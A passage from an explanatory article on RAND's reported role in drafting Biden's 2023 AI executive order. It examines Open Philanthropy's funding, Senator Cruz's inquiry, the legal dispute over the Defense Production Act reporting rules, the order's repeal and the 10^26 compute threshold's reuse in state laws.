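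Open Philanthropy's gifts were unusual in leaving the choice of work to Matheny, so he had more control over it, and the donor less, than with an ordinary client. He told ChinaTalk that RAND's researchers mostly pick their own projects with little direction from above, which would limit his influence as well, although they can only pick projects that someone has funded.

Neither Cruz nor the Examiner produced evidence that Open Philanthropy had asked for any provision of the order or seen a draft. The Examiner cautioned that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating their opinions, and noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny is a clear example. He published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, years before Open Philanthropy existed, and in March 2023, the month before the first gift in the table, he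 suggested to a Senate committee that AI hardware be tracked.

Matheny's views therefore did not come from the money, but the money could have given them more weight by paying for more people to work on them. RAND has a long history of research on military technology and would surely have studied AI without Open Philanthropy's funding, but it is much less certain how many AI specialists it would have had available in 2023.

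The relationship also began before Matheny arrived, with a study to inform Vermont's government about marijuana. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring a report on the consequences of legalisation, but found only $20,000 to help pay for it. RAND's lead researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures paid the $103,000 difference, partly because of "the potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond", according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. Anyone could check the published report for signs of the donor's preferences, but outsiders cannot check RAND's advice to the White House on the order because RAND has not released it.

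## The Senate inquiry, the legal objections and the order's repeal

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked Matheny for RAND's unpublished advice. Other Republicans had already been arguing for nine months that Biden had no legal power to impose the reporting rules, whoever wrote them. Trump revoked the order before either dispute was settled.

### Cruz's letter to Matheny

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee released, he said RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4. He called this unsurprising because, he said, RAND had close ties to AI companies that would benefit from the order and had already helped the administration censor Americans online.

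He gave RAND two weeks, until 27 September, to meet five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises:

- a detailed explanation of RAND's role in drafting the order;
- the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, who had joined from the government since the signing, or whom another organisation had paid for their work at RAND;
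- every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to AI or misinformation;
- a list of meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023;
- all documents and research that RAND had given the federal government since 20 January 2021.

Full answers about RAND's role, its staff and their meetings would have done much to establish who wrote what. The request for documents was far too broad to meet in two weeks, because most of RAND's federal work has nothing to do with AI. RAND could more easily have answered a request for any text it had sent the White House about section 4, and would have found that request more awkward to refuse.

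Cruz supported some of his charges better than others. His evidence that RAND helped draft the order was Politico's reporting and his own claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's proposals, which is at best a loose description. His evidence for the ties to AI companies was grant pages and announcements, which document real connections but don't show that those connections affected any clause.

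The censorship charge is the weakest. Cruz cited two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security. The first, from September 2021, was for a study of which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information. The second, from June 2022, was for a research agenda on the subject. He also cited a RAND report of May 2023 about tracking false claims in virtual worlds. This evidence shows that the government paid RAND to study misinformation, but not that RAND asked any company to remove a post. Cruz connected the contracts with censorship by writing that watchdog groups had raised concerns about "awards like these", with a footnote to a news story about one such group.

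His last piece of evidence was an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested content moderation requirements for AI companies. It came out almost six months after Biden signed the order, so it cannot show what RAND contributed to the drafting. The paper correctly warned that a new president could overturn the order.

Cruz also described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The part closest to that description covers labelling and detecting AI-generated content, whereas the reporting rules that Politico linked to RAND mainly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the security of models. He wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model." Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds.

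Neither RAND nor the committee appears to have published a reply. Cruz belonged to the Senate minority in 2024 and could not compel one by himself. He was in a much stronger position to get one after he became the committee's chairman in January 2025, but Trump revoked the order less than three weeks later. The closest thing to a public answer is the RAND spokesperson's 2025 statement to Fox News.

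### The House Science Committee's doubts

Some members of Congress worried instead about the quality of AI safety research. On 14 December 2023, just before Politico published its story, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to the director of NIST. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, which would be able to fund outside researchers. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), the six wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts. They wanted NIST to award money openly and on scientific merit, and asked for a briefing.

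Neither Foushee's office nor Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) mentions RAND in describing the letter, so the letter is weak evidence of a complaint specifically about RAND. It lends some support to the broader concern that officials were relying on a small group of experts who mostly cited one another. Lawmakers from both parties sent it, unlike Cruz's letter.

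### Did the Defense Production Act allow the reporting rules?

The legal objection also began before Politico's story. At a House hearing on 13 December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), she complained that he had applied the law to AI developers but had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

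The Commerce Department went ahead and, on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, then wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued, according to the Utah Attorney General's summary, that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology. In a passage quoted by Fox News, they also warned that the order could lead to "using the federal government's control over AI for political ends".

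Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the objection in more detail at a House hearing on 21 March, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He argued that the Act exists to protect the country's ability to supply what defence needs, and that there was no shortage of AI. Even if there had been one, he said, making companies file reports would not produce more of it. He also argued that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 bills on the subject.

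Two Democratic answers at the hearing explained why Biden wanted the power but did not really address Chilson's question of whether he had it. Representative Gerald Connolly said that none of the 28 bills had become law and that the president had to act when Congress would not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said the administration had turned to the Act because Congress had failed to legislate.

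The administration's better answer was in section 705 of the Act, which deals with information rather than production. It lets the president require reports from "any person", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. That wording does not require a shortage. Rozman-Kendler told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that Commerce had carried out more than 60 such assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). They covered industries as ordinary as footwear. Chilson's first two arguments would also apply to most of those surveys.

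Commerce developed the argument in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It reasoned that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. Commerce concluded that the government had to know who was building such models and whether it needed to act to encourage more of them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an accident with a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

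This is a reasonable case for a survey but a weaker one for permanent reporting on the safety of commercial products, many of them from companies outside the defence supply chain. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had also signed the letter to NIST, put that point to Raimondo in June. She replied that it was "not tanks and missiles", but that AI, chips, data centres and drones were the modern equivalent, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a critical account by a group that campaigns against regulation.

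Rozman-Kendler had said in May that the survey data would inform safety and security standards for the most advanced models, which helped the critics' case. Mehra (2025), a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, objected to this use of the data in *Executive Orders on AI*. She accepted that section 705 is broad but argued that it covers only information needed to carry out the Act's own purposes, and that Commerce was really preparing to regulate. She compared the order with one of President Clinton's, which a federal appeals court had reviewed in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. The court had looked for a clear connection between Clinton's order and the purpose of the law behind it.

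Mehra weakened her argument by quoting the order's passages on bias, labelling and harm to workers as the reasons for the reporting rules. Those passages come from the opening sections and describe the aims of the whole order, while the reporting rules are in section 4.2, which is mostly about security. She also thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign enemies, and part of section 4.2 came close to doing that.

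Commerce probably had legal authority for the January survey, but its authority to require indefinite reporting would have been less certain. No court ruled on either. The critics were objecting to an approach that Matheny had publicly recommended in April 2023, when he proposed using the Act, but their objection does not depend on whether anyone at RAND spoke to the White House. Chilson and the other three witnesses did not mention RAND in their opening statements in March, and Cruz did not mention the Act in his letter to Matheny.

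### The proposed rule and the repeal

Commerce announced its rule on 9 September 2024, four days before Cruz wrote to Matheny. The rule would have turned the single survey into regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would have to notify Commerce if it was doing a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions about the model's security, the ownership of its weights and its red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

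The rule kept the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters but raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. Commerce expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if 15 had to file. It also said that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use." Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, had exaggerated considerably when she said that companies would have to hand over their secrets "on a daily basis."

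Commerce had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He used Executive Order 14148, the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and there is no sign that RAND's part in the drafting was a major reason for it. On 23 January he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

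The repeal removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. Trump's officials later threatened to use the Act to give the military wider use of Anthropic's products even if the company objected, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. That would have been a much more forceful use of the law than asking for reports.

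### The 10^26 threshold in later laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the best-known number in the repealed order. The total includes any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, while the order would have required them to report to the government in confidence.

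New York's legislature used the same figure in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, along with a test based on training cost. While the act awaited the governor's decision, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described it as a possible second major state law of this kind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

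Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the Biden administration had also used a compute threshold in January 2025, in a rule restricting exports of model weights. Legislators in California and New York could have copied the 10^26 threshold from the order, so the threshold's survival is evidence of the order's influence. It is evidence of RAND's influence only if RAND supplied the number, which remains unproven.

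### How the episode has been used since

Critics have continued to cite RAND's reported role in drafting the order since its repeal. Fox News did so in 2025 when it presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI plans. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner wrote again about the network around him, citing its documents on Ben Buchanan's hiring.

By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism as a whole. Forlini reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to push the military into submission. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". None of these remarks was about RAND or the 2023 order. But like Cruz, the officials treated a connection to the movement as a reason to distrust a policy, without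 showing what was wrong with the policy itself.

Outsiders with a more direct stake than RAND, which had no models to sell, have influenced Trump's decisions too. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he indefinitely postponed an order on voluntary government testing of advanced models after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop such models.

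### When the White House records open

Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request records from a former president's White House five years after he leaves office, which for Biden is 20 January 2030. Some categories, including confidential advice between a president and his advisers, can stay closed for up to 12 years, which for Biden is until January 2037. It is uncertain whether text from an outside think tank would count as such advice. A congressional committee can ask for records sooner if it needs them for its work.

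Some of the evidence may be available before 2030, because the Commerce Department and the White House science office are subject to the Freedom of Information Act and anyone can already request their 2023 correspondence with RAND. The National Security Council is not subject to the act, so anything RAND sent only to the council's staff will probably stay unavailable until 2030 unless RAND publishes it.
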